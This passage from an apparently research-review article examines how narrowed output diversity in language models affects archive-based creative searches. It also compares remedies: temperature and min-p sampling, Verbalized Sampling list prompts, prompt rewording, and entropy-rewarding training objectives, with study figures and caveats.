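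*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found a different exception when it followed stories over repeated rounds in networks of people, AI or both. The AI-only network began with the most diverse stories, but they became less diverse over time. The mixed network began about as diverse as the human one and ended as the most diverse of the three.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI on the same story prompts, then tested combinations of the two. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In the all-human chains, a different person handled each stage. In the all-AI chains, AI agents handled every stage. Human raters found the all-AI stories more creative, but those stories were less diverse than the all-human ones. The study provides a matched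 human comparison, though for a staged writing task with only 20 to 30 chains of each kind.

The team then put people in one role in otherwise all-AI chains. Diversity rose much more when people planned or revised the stories than when they drafted or reviewed them. Human revision made the stories less creative, but human planning kept creativity at the AI level. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what was in a story, while people more often removed or transformed it. That may be why the variety in the human plans survived the later AI stages.

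## What happens when a model with narrowed output supplies the candidates for a search?

In a search for stories or ideas, a language model can propose candidates, judge their quality and assign each one its descriptor. Narrowing can affect all three jobs, and it damages the archive differently in each.

### Three jobs, three kinds of loss

A model that proposes a narrow range of candidates leaves some cells empty, like the missing limericks in QDAIF's poetry grid. This is easy to notice because coverage, the share of cells filled, is low. If the judge scores familiar text higher, the search fills every cell with its most conventional candidate, and neither coverage nor the QD score reveals the problem.

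A narrow classifier gives different texts the same label. Suppose the lighthouse archive sorts stories by tone, and the model calls almost every sad story "reflective". A bitter story and a gentle one then compete for one cell, and the search discards one of them, so the archive doesn't show that the proposer wrote both. The classifier can also put two near-copies in different cells, which raises coverage without adding variety. No one seems to have measured how often tuning causes either error.

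Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) guard against such errors in *EliteReplay*, which searches for varied database queries that answer the same question. A separate model labels each query's approach during the search, but a program measures the final variety by comparing the structure of the queries.

If one model writes, scores and labels the stories, it can have the same blind spot in all three jobs. It might rarely write unsentimental endings, give them low scores and have no label for them. The archive would still fill up with high-scoring stories, and none of its statistics would show that such endings were missing.

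Röpke and colleagues found a related fault in their system for evolving mathematics problems. One model rewrites the problems, and each problem's score is based on how often that same model solves it. The team used GPT-5 mini to identify invalid problems. With the original model, high-scoring problems were less likely to be invalid, so the score filtered out mistakes as intended. After the model had trained on evolved problems, high-scoring ones were more likely to be invalid. The team suspects that a stronger solver struggles to write problems that are both new and correct. This fault affects correctness rather than variety, but the model's own score also failed to reveal it.

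### Four thousand ideas, two hundred different ones

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) shows how much a proposer can repeat itself. The study generated 4,000 research ideas on each topic so that it could select the best. It counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any earlier idea on the topic. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the number of distinct ideas levelled off.

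The figure of 200 depends on the threshold, since different ideas on one topic can exceed 0.8. Each new idea also has to differ from a growing number of earlier ones, so even a varied source would show some decline. But a 95% loss is probably too large for the threshold alone to explain.

Filtering the ideas was hard too. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which revisits the study, notes that the model that ranked the ideas agreed with human reviewers 53.3% of the time. The reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, so a better judge might not have helped much.

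### What a parent in the prompt changes

Repeating one request draws every answer from the same distribution, whereas each parent in a prompt gives a different distribution for the next text.

Suppose a model writes a tragic horror story about the lighthouse once in 100 attempts and a happy horror story once in 10,000, but writes a happy one once in 50 attempts when given a tragic one as the parent. Plain sampling would need 10,000 attempts on average to get a happy horror story. A search would need about 100 attempts to get the tragic one, then about 150 more to get the happy one if it chose the tragic story as the parent a third of the time. The archive makes this possible by keeping the first horror story even if it is weak.

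*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares evolutionary search with plain prompting for writing programs that control mobile networks. Every version used Claude Haiku 4.5 and made 64 proposals in each of ten runs. Plain prompting improved little after the first few proposals, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving. However, the comparison measured only the best program's score, and the evolutionary versions also received feedback on earlier programs.

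Moussa and colleagues measured variety directly. Their proposer was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a base model they did not train during the search. The search more than doubled the number of cells filled by the initial samples, and it found more distinct solutions than direct sampling with the same number of generations. However, the prompts named a target approach and showed a parent, and the search favoured approaches that the archive lacked. Some of the gain may have come from naming the target. For QDAIF's poems, naming the target worked about as well without an archive as with one.

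### Rewriting that returns to the same forms

A parent helps a search only if rewriting it produces something new. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested whether it does by having a model repeatedly rewrite small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They ran 150 chains of 300 steps each, one for every combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. Every valid rewrite became the next parent, whatever its quality. To separate structure from detail, they also reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the loops and conditions but not specifics such as "left" or "right".

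In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the rewrites repeated a skeleton that had already appeared, which leaves at most about 20 new skeletons in 300 steps. Many chains alternated between a few programs or stayed on one. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, did not converge in this way, so the language allows many more forms than the model used. The prompt contained only the current program, so the model had no record of the forms it had already produced.

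Studies have found similar drift when models repeatedly rewrite prose. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites, using six models and three tasks. Toxicity quickly fell to near zero, and different models sometimes moved the same property in opposite directions. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the stories in a single 50-step chain stayed close in meaning from generation 14 to 41. Gurkan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hintze and colleagues that alternated between generating an image and describing it. Its 700 chains, run across seven temperature settings, ended in 12 visual motifs, such as stock scenes.

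An archive reduces drift because the search can return to an early parent at any time. But the archive's grid preserves variety only in the traits it measures, so a story can stay in the same cell through 20 rewrites while its names and setting move towards those the model generates most often. These experiments mostly used post-trained models, so they don't show how much of the drift comes from tuning.

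A search with an archive is also unlikely to find texts that the model almost never writes from any parent. Suppose the chance of producing a certain kind of text at each step is at most q, whichever parent is in the prompt. The chance of finding one in n steps is then at most n × q. If q is one in 100,000, a search with 2,000 steps has at most a 2% chance. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes the same limit in its own search, which works only if the model gives enough probability to programs near the correct one.

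A plateau in coverage doesn't prove that a search has reached this limit. In *TurboEvolve* (2026), the number of filled cells rose quickly and then fluctuated. That number can't fall in standard MAP-Elites, so TurboEvolve must sometimes lose or reassign solutions, which could also hold coverage down.

### Does novelty improve the result?

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models that write more novel candidates do better at search, as one might expect if narrow proposers limit it. The team, which is not the one behind *Verbalized Sampling*, ran the same 30-generation evolutionary search with 15 post-trained models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Mistral models. There were eight tasks, two each of planning a short route between cities, improving a prompt, finding an equation that fits data, and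 writing a rule for packing items into bins.

The team measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier solution. A breakthrough was any improvement on the best score so far, and the breakthrough rate was the share of generations with one. They tested how well each measure predicted the final score across 119 combinations of model and task. Each coefficient is the change in final score, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

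| Predictor, used alone | Coefficient | p-value | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.027 | 0.71 | 0.1% |
| Novelty at the start | −0.042 | 0.68 | 0.2% |
| Score without any search | 0.322 | 0.016 | 10.3% |
| Breakthrough rate | 0.445 | below 0.001 | 19.8% |

Frequent small improvements predicted a good result, but novelty had almost no predictive value. Mistral-24B-Instruct had the highest average final score, 81.6 out of 100, although six models scored higher than it without a search. GPT-4o, which scored highest without a search, averaged 77.4 after the search.

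Breakthroughs and final scores are linked partly by construction, because all runs on a task started from the same solutions and the final score is the starting score plus the improvements. A second measure avoids some of this circularity by counting how often a new candidate beat its own parents, whether or not it beat the overall best. Its coefficient was 0.528 in a regression that also included the score without search and the average distance between parents and offspring.

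The team also replaced some of the new candidates with ones from a model that was worse at improving on parent candidates, though about as good without a search. Performance fell steadily on a 60-city route task and on bin packing, and less consistently on prompt optimisation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the team notes that changing the model also changes other things, such as how it reasons.

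Within a generation, novelty was associated with a higher chance of a breakthrough when the candidates stayed close together, but not when they were widely scattered. New ideas seem to have helped most near solutions that already worked.

### From one score to an archive

These results come from searches for one best solution. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the program chose parents from the top 20% of the population and discarded low scorers when the population was full. A novel candidate with a poor score therefore soon disappeared, and novelty counted only if it led to a better solution. In an archive, such a candidate could count immediately by filling an empty cell.

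Small improvements still matter in an archive because they raise the quality of the filled cells. But a model that only refines its parents could turn three good lighthouse stories into three excellent ones and never write the fourth kind. The study also found slightly fewer breakthroughs when good solutions were spread over several regions, as an archive is meant to spread them. That spread may therefore make it harder to find a single best solution, though Mouret and Clune found that it helped on a task full of dead ends.

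The value of variety also depends on how a search uses it. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) has a model write many different plans for a programming problem and turn them into programs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least one of 200 attempts was correct on 77.0% of problems, compared with 60.6% for ordinary repeated sampling. Across the models and methods tested, the diversity of the ideas predicted the gain from search. Varied attempts help here even if most of them fail, because one correct program is enough, whereas each candidate in the evolutionary search had to build on earlier ones.

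The study tested 15 models, none of them a base model, so it can't show how preference tuning affects a proposer. It also can't show whether small improvements in a judge's score make stories better, because it scored every task with mechanical tests or metrics.

### Different models in one search

Using several models as proposers is one way to widen the range of candidates. Donaghy and Rastogi (May 2026), in *DEI*, tested this on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other in a simulated computer memory. The grid's two descriptors were how much of the memory a program touched and the product of its length and survival time. A program's quality score depended on its survival in battles against a pool of opponents.

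Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) each ran a separate search. In 90% of steps, the model altered a stored program; otherwise it wrote a new one. After every round, each search sent its best program to the others, which added it to their opponents and stored it if its cell was empty. The baselines were four searches that all used the same model, and one search with a single model. Each set-up made about 250 calls per round in total. For the groups of four, the table shows the four archives merged, keeping the best program in each cell.

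| Set-up | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting one model's calls across four searches did not increase coverage, but giving each search a different model did. With different models, 42% to 48% of the programs a search received from the others landed in cells that were empty in its own archive. When all four searches used the same model, the share was 9% to 14% for three of the models and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

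The QD scores are harder to interpret. Most of the mixed group's gain over the single search came from scores per filled cell, which were about 75% higher. But a program's score depends on its opponents, and these differed between set-ups. Opponents affect coverage less, although they influence how long a program survives and so which cell it belongs to. The QD scores are also reported inconsistently. According to a caption in the paper, the same-model group kept the highest QD score to the end, which contradicts the table.

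Leaving aside the effect of parents, dividing a fixed number of calls equally among several models gives expected coverage at least as high as the models' average, but not necessarily higher than the best model's. Donaghy and Rastogi's conclusion that different models give higher expected coverage than any single one for the same number of calls is therefore not always true. If a model has probability p of filling a given cell on each call, n calls leave the cell empty with probability (1 − p)^n. If the n calls are divided equally among several models, the probability that the cell stays empty is the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model would leave it empty after n calls of its own, which is never more than their ordinary average.

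Suppose one model writes romance 90% of the time and horror 10%, and another does the reverse. Four calls to either model cover 1.34 genres on average, while two calls to each cover 1.98. But if one model writes both genres equally often and the other writes only romance, four calls to the first cover 1.88 genres on average, and two calls to each cover only 1.75. The published coverage figures don't list each model separately, so they can't show whether the mixed group covered more than the best single model.

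The gain also depends on the models having different gaps. In open-ended writing, they often produce the same things, such as the river metaphor for time. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that tuned models settle on particular answers in tasks that call for randomness, and that a base model from one family can predict where another family's tuned model will settle. If four models all tend to write the same story, dividing the calls among them won't add much. Core War programs may leave more room for differences, and the few runs in that one game don't show how large the gain would be for fiction. The opposite drifts in the telephone-game study suggest that models can still differ in how they rewrite a parent, even when their first answers are similar.

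### Would a base model be a better proposer?

No published experiment seems to have compared a base model with its preference-tuned version as the proposer in the same archive search. The closest evidence comes from sampling without an archive.

Moussa and colleagues compared their base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, drawing 128 answers to each question. Models trained with four existing methods kept only 30% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies, although three of the methods were meant to protect variety or success over many attempts. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because another 128 samples from the base model would also miss some of its rarer strategies. On questions with two valid readings, the base model produced correct queries for both readings in 37.0% of cases, compared with 4.2% after standard GRPO. However, the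 trained models were much more reliable. On one benchmark, they were right on 52% to 56% of single attempts, compared with 25% for the base model.

Preference-tuned models show a similar trade-off between diversity and quality. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that, on open-ended requests, the base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned version, but the tuned version's reward score was 5.95 times as high. In *Think Less, Label Better* (2025), questions about telecommunications had an average similarity of 0.35 when a base model wrote them and 0.65 when a tuned model did, but the base model was also larger.

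An archive can use a proposer that often fails, but each failure uses up a call and gives the judge another chance to overrate a bad text. A base model also can't reliably follow an instruction such as "rewrite this as a tragedy", so it usually needs example texts in the prompt, as in QDAIF's first experiments.

Tuning can also make a proposer better. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-9B before and after fine-tuning, using each version for 80 steps to improve a program that trains a small language model. The fine-tuned version reached a lower validation loss, both with reasoning (0.979 versus 0.983) and without it (0.983 versus 0.997). The paper attributes this to better and more diverse candidates, but the loss measures only the best program, not their diversity. The model was also tuned for the search task, not on people's preferences.

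In *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), a base model drafts training examples and a tuned model refines them. On GSM8K, training on the refined examples gave a 101% improvement over training on examples from the tuned model alone. An archive search could combine the models in a similar way, with a base model writing candidates for empty cells and a tuned model improving those in filled cells. Testing this would require a judge from another model family. It would also require a measure of variety that doesn't depend on the grid, because the tuned model's refinements could make the drafts sound alike while every cell stayed full.

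## Can prompting or sampling bring the variety back?

Most users can't retrain a chat model, but they can change the prompt and how the model samples tokens. New sampling methods have helped little so far. Asking for several answers at once helps much more, though researchers disagree about whether prompting can repair mode collapse caused by training.

### Higher temperatures and min-p sampling

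Suppose a single token decides which of three coffee jokes a model tells. At a temperature of 1, the police joke has a probability of 98% and the other two have 1% each. At a temperature of 1.5, the police joke still has a probability of 91%, so five draws would all give that joke 64% of the time. At a temperature of 2, its probability is 83%, and the chance of five copies is 40%.

The same temperature applies to the rest of the text. Suppose the joke has 20 other positions, and at each one a single sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, while 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the unsuitable tokens together get 9%, and at 2 they get half. They gain proportionally more than the other two jokes because raising the temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor, and each unsuitable token starts out far less likely than either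 joke. The chance of avoiding unsuitable tokens at all 20 positions falls from 98% at a temperature of 1 to 15% at 1.5, and to about one in a million at 2. The text becomes nonsense before the model reliably tells a different joke, much as text-davinci-002 produced nonsense before it stopped giving its stock answer about bugs.

The trade-off between diversity and quality is milder over a moderate range of temperatures. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, generated poems with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Higher temperatures generally raised diversity and lowered quality.

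Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable. At each position it discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2, the cut-off for the three jokes is 8.3%. The two rarer jokes, at 8.4% each, are just above it, while min-p removes all the unsuitable tokens elsewhere. At a temperature of 1, the cut-off would be 9.8%, and min-p would remove both rarer jokes too. Min-p only removes options, so any extra variety has to come from the higher temperature it makes usable.

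When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p on their open-ended requests, it slightly reduced extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs of answers to the same prompt still had a similarity above 0.7. In the original version of their paper, they concluded from this that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods.

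They also doubt that min-p raises diversity at all, citing *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), an earlier critique with the same lead author. It reanalysed human ratings released by min-p's developers. According to the critique, the developers had left out a third of the scores, and the ratings showed no advantage over standard sampling in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. The developers then added a second human study, which they read as support for min-p, but the critique found no advantage there either.

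By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that poems by Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B became more diverse and lower in quality when they raised the min-p fraction from 0 to 0.1. This is hard to explain, because a higher fraction removes more tokens, which should reduce diversity. The result is weak support for min-p as a remedy.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of just one joke. In the paper's example, the model gives five different jokes, including a pun on "depresso" (0.10) and the joke about cold brew taking a gap year (0.07). A multi-turn version then asks for five more in the same conversation, and another asks the model to reason before it answers.

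The team's explanation is that each kind of request has a different most likely response. When the request is for one joke, the most likely response is the most typical joke. When it is for five jokes, the most likely response is a list, and a list that repeated one joke five times would be unlikely. If the request also asks for probabilities, the most likely response is a list with numbers attached, which could describe how common each joke is. So even a model that always gives its most likely response will produce some variety when asked for a list.

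The team assumes a completely collapsed model, which has exactly one response to each prompt. If software picks uniformly at random from the model's list of k jokes, each joke has a probability of 1/k. If it instead picks according to the probabilities the model states, joke i has probability p_i. If the list contains every possible joke and each p_i equals the base model's probability for that joke, the picks reproduce the base model's distribution exactly. If each p_i is off by at most ε, so is each joke's probability of being picked.

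The proof shows that asking for responses with their probabilities could recover the base model's distribution, but a list of five leaves out nearly all possible jokes, and the proof doesn't establish that the stated probabilities are accurate. The creative-writing experiments collect 30 texts per prompt, five from each call, and count them all equally, without using the probabilities to select among them. If Verbalized Sampling beats a plain list there, the request for probabilities must have changed the texts themselves.

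### How much of the gain comes from the list?

The team tested 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes on models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average semantic diversity, the mean pairwise distance multiplied by 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five texts | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
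| Five texts with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for a list of texts with their probabilities, produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one text. Asking for a list without probabilities produced outputs 1.3 to 2.0 times as diverse, which accounts for about 60% of the gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. Adding the probabilities raised the list's diversity score by another 6% to 20%.

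Quality fell slightly on average, with scores from the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one to three points lower than when asking for one text. Some drops were larger, such as seven points for poems by Llama 3.1 70B.

Zhang and colleagues also report that more capable models benefit more from the method. For poems written with the basic version, this trend comes from Google's models, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 points of diversity and Flash gained 6.2. GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1 mini (4.6 points against 6.4). Over several turns, the two GPT models gained about the same (5.6 and 5.4 points), and the larger one gained clearly more only when the prompt also asked for reasoning (15.0 points against 6.6).

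The paper's summary reports that the method improved human evaluation scores by 25.7%. In these evaluations, people rated how different two texts were, not how good they were, on a scale from 1 to 4. The 25.7% figure matches only the result for poems, whose average rating rose from 1.90 to 2.39. The average rose by 12% for stories and 64% for jokes.

| Human rating of diversity | One text | Five texts | Five with probabilities |
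|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For stories and poems, the probabilities appear to help more when variety is measured with these ratings than with embeddings. Readers saw almost no benefit from a plain list of stories. But each average comes from about 30 pairs, all written by one model, so the difference between the two measures may be due to chance.

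Another headline figure, measured on Tülu 3 70B, is that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. When asked for one text at a time, the base model had a diversity of 22.5, which fell to 5.3 after DPO. Verbalized Sampling raised it to about 15, which reaches two thirds of the base model's level and restores about 56% of the diversity lost in training.

Synthetic training data provide a test that doesn't rely on embeddings or raters. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, another model supplied worked answers, and the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 27.2% before fine-tuning. It fell to 26.1% with questions requested one at a time and rose to 30.5% with lists, 32.7% with probabilities and 34.8% with probabilities over several turns. Here too, switching from single requests to a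 plain list achieved about two thirds of the gain from the basic version of Verbalized Sampling.

### Lists that repeat

A list prompt stops a model from repeating itself within one response, but the next call may return the same list. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state. When each call requested one answer, 95 of 100 answers were California, and only one other state appeared. With Verbalized Sampling, they collected 100 answers in five calls of 20. California appeared five times, and 20 states appeared in total. Five identical lists of 20 states would give the same counts.

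Mean pairwise distance falls only slightly with this kind of repetition. Suppose a model writes the same five jokes in each of six calls, and any two different jokes are equally far apart. Only 75 of the 435 pairs among the 30 texts are duplicates, so the set scores 83% as high as 30 different jokes would. The diversity figures for lists could therefore hide a lot of repetition between calls.

Asking for more answers in the same conversation helps because the earlier answers stay in the prompt, just as an archive search includes stored texts in its prompts. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, Claude 4 Sonnet covered an average of 61% of the correct answers with separate calls and 80% over several turns. Across all the models, average coverage was 10% for single requests, 64% for lists, 67% for Verbalized Sampling and 71% for the multi-turn version.

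An independent test found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as or worse than a plain request to generate all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers with GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

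These prompts also differed in format. With the format of that original prompt but no probabilities, coverage was slightly lower still (76.3% and 83.0%). So the format seems to have lowered coverage more than the probabilities raised it, and a user may do better by experimenting with how to ask for a list. These coverage figures are for questions with a known set of answers, so we can't tell from them whether the probabilities matter more for stories. The paper's conclusion is also based on a second set of prompts, NB-Curated.

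### What do the stated probabilities mean?

The number beside a joke could describe how often the chat model would tell it when asked for one joke, how often a base model would, or how often people would, and these frequencies can be very different.

The probabilities a chat model states are a poor guide to the answers it gives when asked for only one. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models for a traveller's probability of choosing each of 300 US airports. In a pilot study with Llama 3.3 70B, they compared the stated distribution with repeated single choices. The single choices had collapsed but the stated distribution had not, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two was 0.64 and 0.61, where the maximum is 1 or about 0.69, depending on the units.

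A similar gap appears in work on confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found that the confidence models express in words is less reliable than the confidence implied by their token probabilities, and more often too high. That research is about confidence that an answer is correct, so it applies only indirectly to jokes, which have no correct answer.

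Zhang and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that models state resemble the data that base models learn from. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to list all the US states with a probability for each, and compared the results with the distribution of states in about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from the web distribution was 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Claude. It was 0.44 for a plain list, which names each state once and so treats all 50 as equally likely.

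The stated numbers evidently contain information about which states are prominent, but they may not come from a hidden distribution. A model could produce similar numbers from what it has learned about the states' populations. The team calls the test a proof of concept on a toy task.

To simulate a population, asking a model to state the distribution of people's answers often works better than sampling answers one at a time. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with human data from economic games and personality surveys. General-purpose models tended to underestimate how varied people's responses are, and most came closer to the human distribution when they stated it than when they were sampled. Models fine-tuned on behavioural data came closer when sampled. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning on individual people's choices makes a model's sampled choices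 vary as people's do, whereas general post-training leaves a model able to describe variety that it doesn't produce.

A stated distribution can also be consistent but wrong. In the airport study, each model's most likely destinations settled quickly over repeated requests. But the distributions from Llama models of different sizes diverged from one another by 0.36 to 0.50, more than the 0.13 to 0.33 from changing the traveller or other details of the prompt. These distributions differ so much that at most one can be close to what real travellers would choose.

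It isn't clear that the stated probabilities help, even when software uses them to pick an answer. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models played people being persuaded to donate to charity. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies, and software chose one. The team measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the models' final donations and those of real participants, where 0 is a perfect match. The gap was 0.39 with single replies and 0.29 with plain lists. It was 0.25 when software chose among five replies according to their stated probabilities, and 0.20 when the model decided how many replies to write and software chose among them at random. The last two set-ups differed in both the number of replies and the method of choosing, so the result doesn't prove that using the probabilities did harm, but most of the improvement over single replies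 was possible without them.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested simpler changes that still ask for one answer. They reworded the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" in five ways, all fixed before they collected any data. One version added the word "creative", and another asked for an original metaphor without clichés. A third told the model to draw inspiration from an unexpected domain, a fourth told it that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a fifth told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Each of 15 models gave 50 answers to each wording for each of 12 topics.

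The team used three embedding measures of diversity, each calculated within models, between models' average answers, and over all answers pooled. Each rewording produced more diverse answers than the original prompt in 80% to 92% of the comparisons. The poet prompt had the largest effect. It raised the effective number of directions in which answers varied, from 17 to 29 within a single model and from 44 to 120 for all 15 models pooled. Longer answers can't explain these gains, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

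The rewordings did much less to separate the models from one another. On one of the three measures, mean dissimilarity, the differences between the models' average answers didn't grow at all. A user who sends the same poet prompt to several companies' models will get more variety from each, but the models' answers may still resemble one another on average.

It is also unclear how many new ideas the prompts produced. A language model sorted the answers by their core idea. Among those it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The share of answers the model couldn't classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The unclassified answers might contain the freshest metaphors or the least coherent ones. The team didn't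 measure quality, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Other methods vary the prompt from one call to the next, which could reduce the repetition that remains when the wording is fixed. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several, including String Seed of Thought, which injects random strings.

### Can collapse be repaired without training?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that training determines the loss of diversity. They write that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, only by changing how the finished model is used. But Schaeffer and colleagues hold that simple prompts reliably raise measured diversity, so nobody has shown that the remedy must come from training.

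The two teams tested different things. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the model's reasoning, which changed the format of the output, but they kept the request the same. They didn't ask for a list, for probabilities or for an unusual answer. Even for stories, where suppressing the reasoning helped slightly, diversity rose by only 0.046, compared with the 0.34 that training had removed. They were right to advise users against switching off reasoning as a remedy, but their broader conclusion about inference doesn't follow. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the min-p argument applies here too, since one failed intervention doesn't rule out the others.

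Both sets of results can be true because a model has a separate distribution of answers for every prompt. Training can set the weights so that the distribution for "Write a metaphor about time" is narrow, and changing the output format won't widen it. But the same weights may give a much broader distribution for "Write five metaphors about time". Prompting therefore works around the collapse without repairing it, and people who type the plain request will still get the river metaphor.

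Prompting also works only if the model can still produce the missing answers. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can eventually leave a model unable to express the opposing view on request. The results for Tülu 3 suggest that ordinary post-training preserves much more of what a model can produce, but they come from one model family and one measure of diversity. Running list prompts and Verbalized Sampling on every released version of Olmo 3 would show at which stage, if any, the variety becomes hard to recover.

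## Can training reward variety as well as quality?

Prompting can draw varied answers from a model whose output has narrowed, but its answers to plain requests stay narrow. To make those more varied, researchers have changed the training objective, the reward, the way training compares answers, and the data. These methods usually raise measured diversity. Their effect on quality is less certain because, in the results below, quality was judged by models or mechanical checks rather than by people.

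### Separate weights for variety and for the reference

The KL penalty's coefficient, β, weights both variety and agreement with the reference model, so Slocum and colleagues give each its own coefficient. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (Diverse Preference Learning in the paper's title), maximises

J(π) = E[R(y)] + α · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y)]

where H(π) = −E[log π(y)] is the entropy of the model in training. If α = β, this is the ordinary objective. Otherwise, collecting the terms gives J(π) = E[R(y) + β log π_ref(y) − α log π(y)]. This has the form of the ordinary objective with α as the penalty's coefficient and π_ref(y)^(β/α) in place of π_ref(y), so the same derivation gives the optimum

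π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(R(y)/α) / Z

If raters prefer A to B by 60/40 and the reference model gives both equally often, the optimal model at α = β = 0.1 gives A 98% of the time. Raising α to 1 while keeping β at 0.1 changes the ratio of A to B to exp(ln 1.5) = 1.5, which restores the 60/40 split.

An ordinary penalty with β = 1 would also give 60/40 here, but it would give full weight to the reference model's probabilities. In the earlier example, where the reference favours A by 90/10 but 60% of raters prefer B, the optimal model under this penalty produces B only 14% of the time. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it produces B 55% of the time.

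The weight on agreement with the reference hasn't changed, and the optimum still ranks the answers in the same order. But the reference probabilities are now raised to the power β/α, which flattens them. If two answers earn the same reward and one is a million times less likely under the reference, it is only about four times less likely at the new optimum. There are far more strange texts than sensible ones, so a model that reached this optimum could write a lot of nonsense unless the reward model scored nonsense very low. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results between α = β and α = 1.

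The new optimum is the old one with a temperature of α/β applied to whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, which can change the order of the answers. Suppose a model starts a joke with "Why" 60% of the time and with "Coffee" 40%. After "Why" it tells the police joke 70% of the time and another joke otherwise, and after "Coffee" it always tells the gap-year joke. The police joke is then the most likely, at 42%. An ordinary temperature of 2 makes "Why" less likely, and also makes the police joke less likely after "Why", so the police joke falls to 33% and the gap-year joke leads with 45%. A temperature of 2 on whole answers keeps the police joke ahead, at 38% to 37%.

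Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO version of the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. The quality measures were scores from a GPT-4o-mini judge, scores from a separate reward model, and the answers' likelihood under the reference model. The method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine plots, and also beat DPO with min-p and two other sampling methods on six. Training rewarded entropy rather than any of the three diversity measures. However, two of those measures, like one of the quality measures, relied on GPT-4o-mini.

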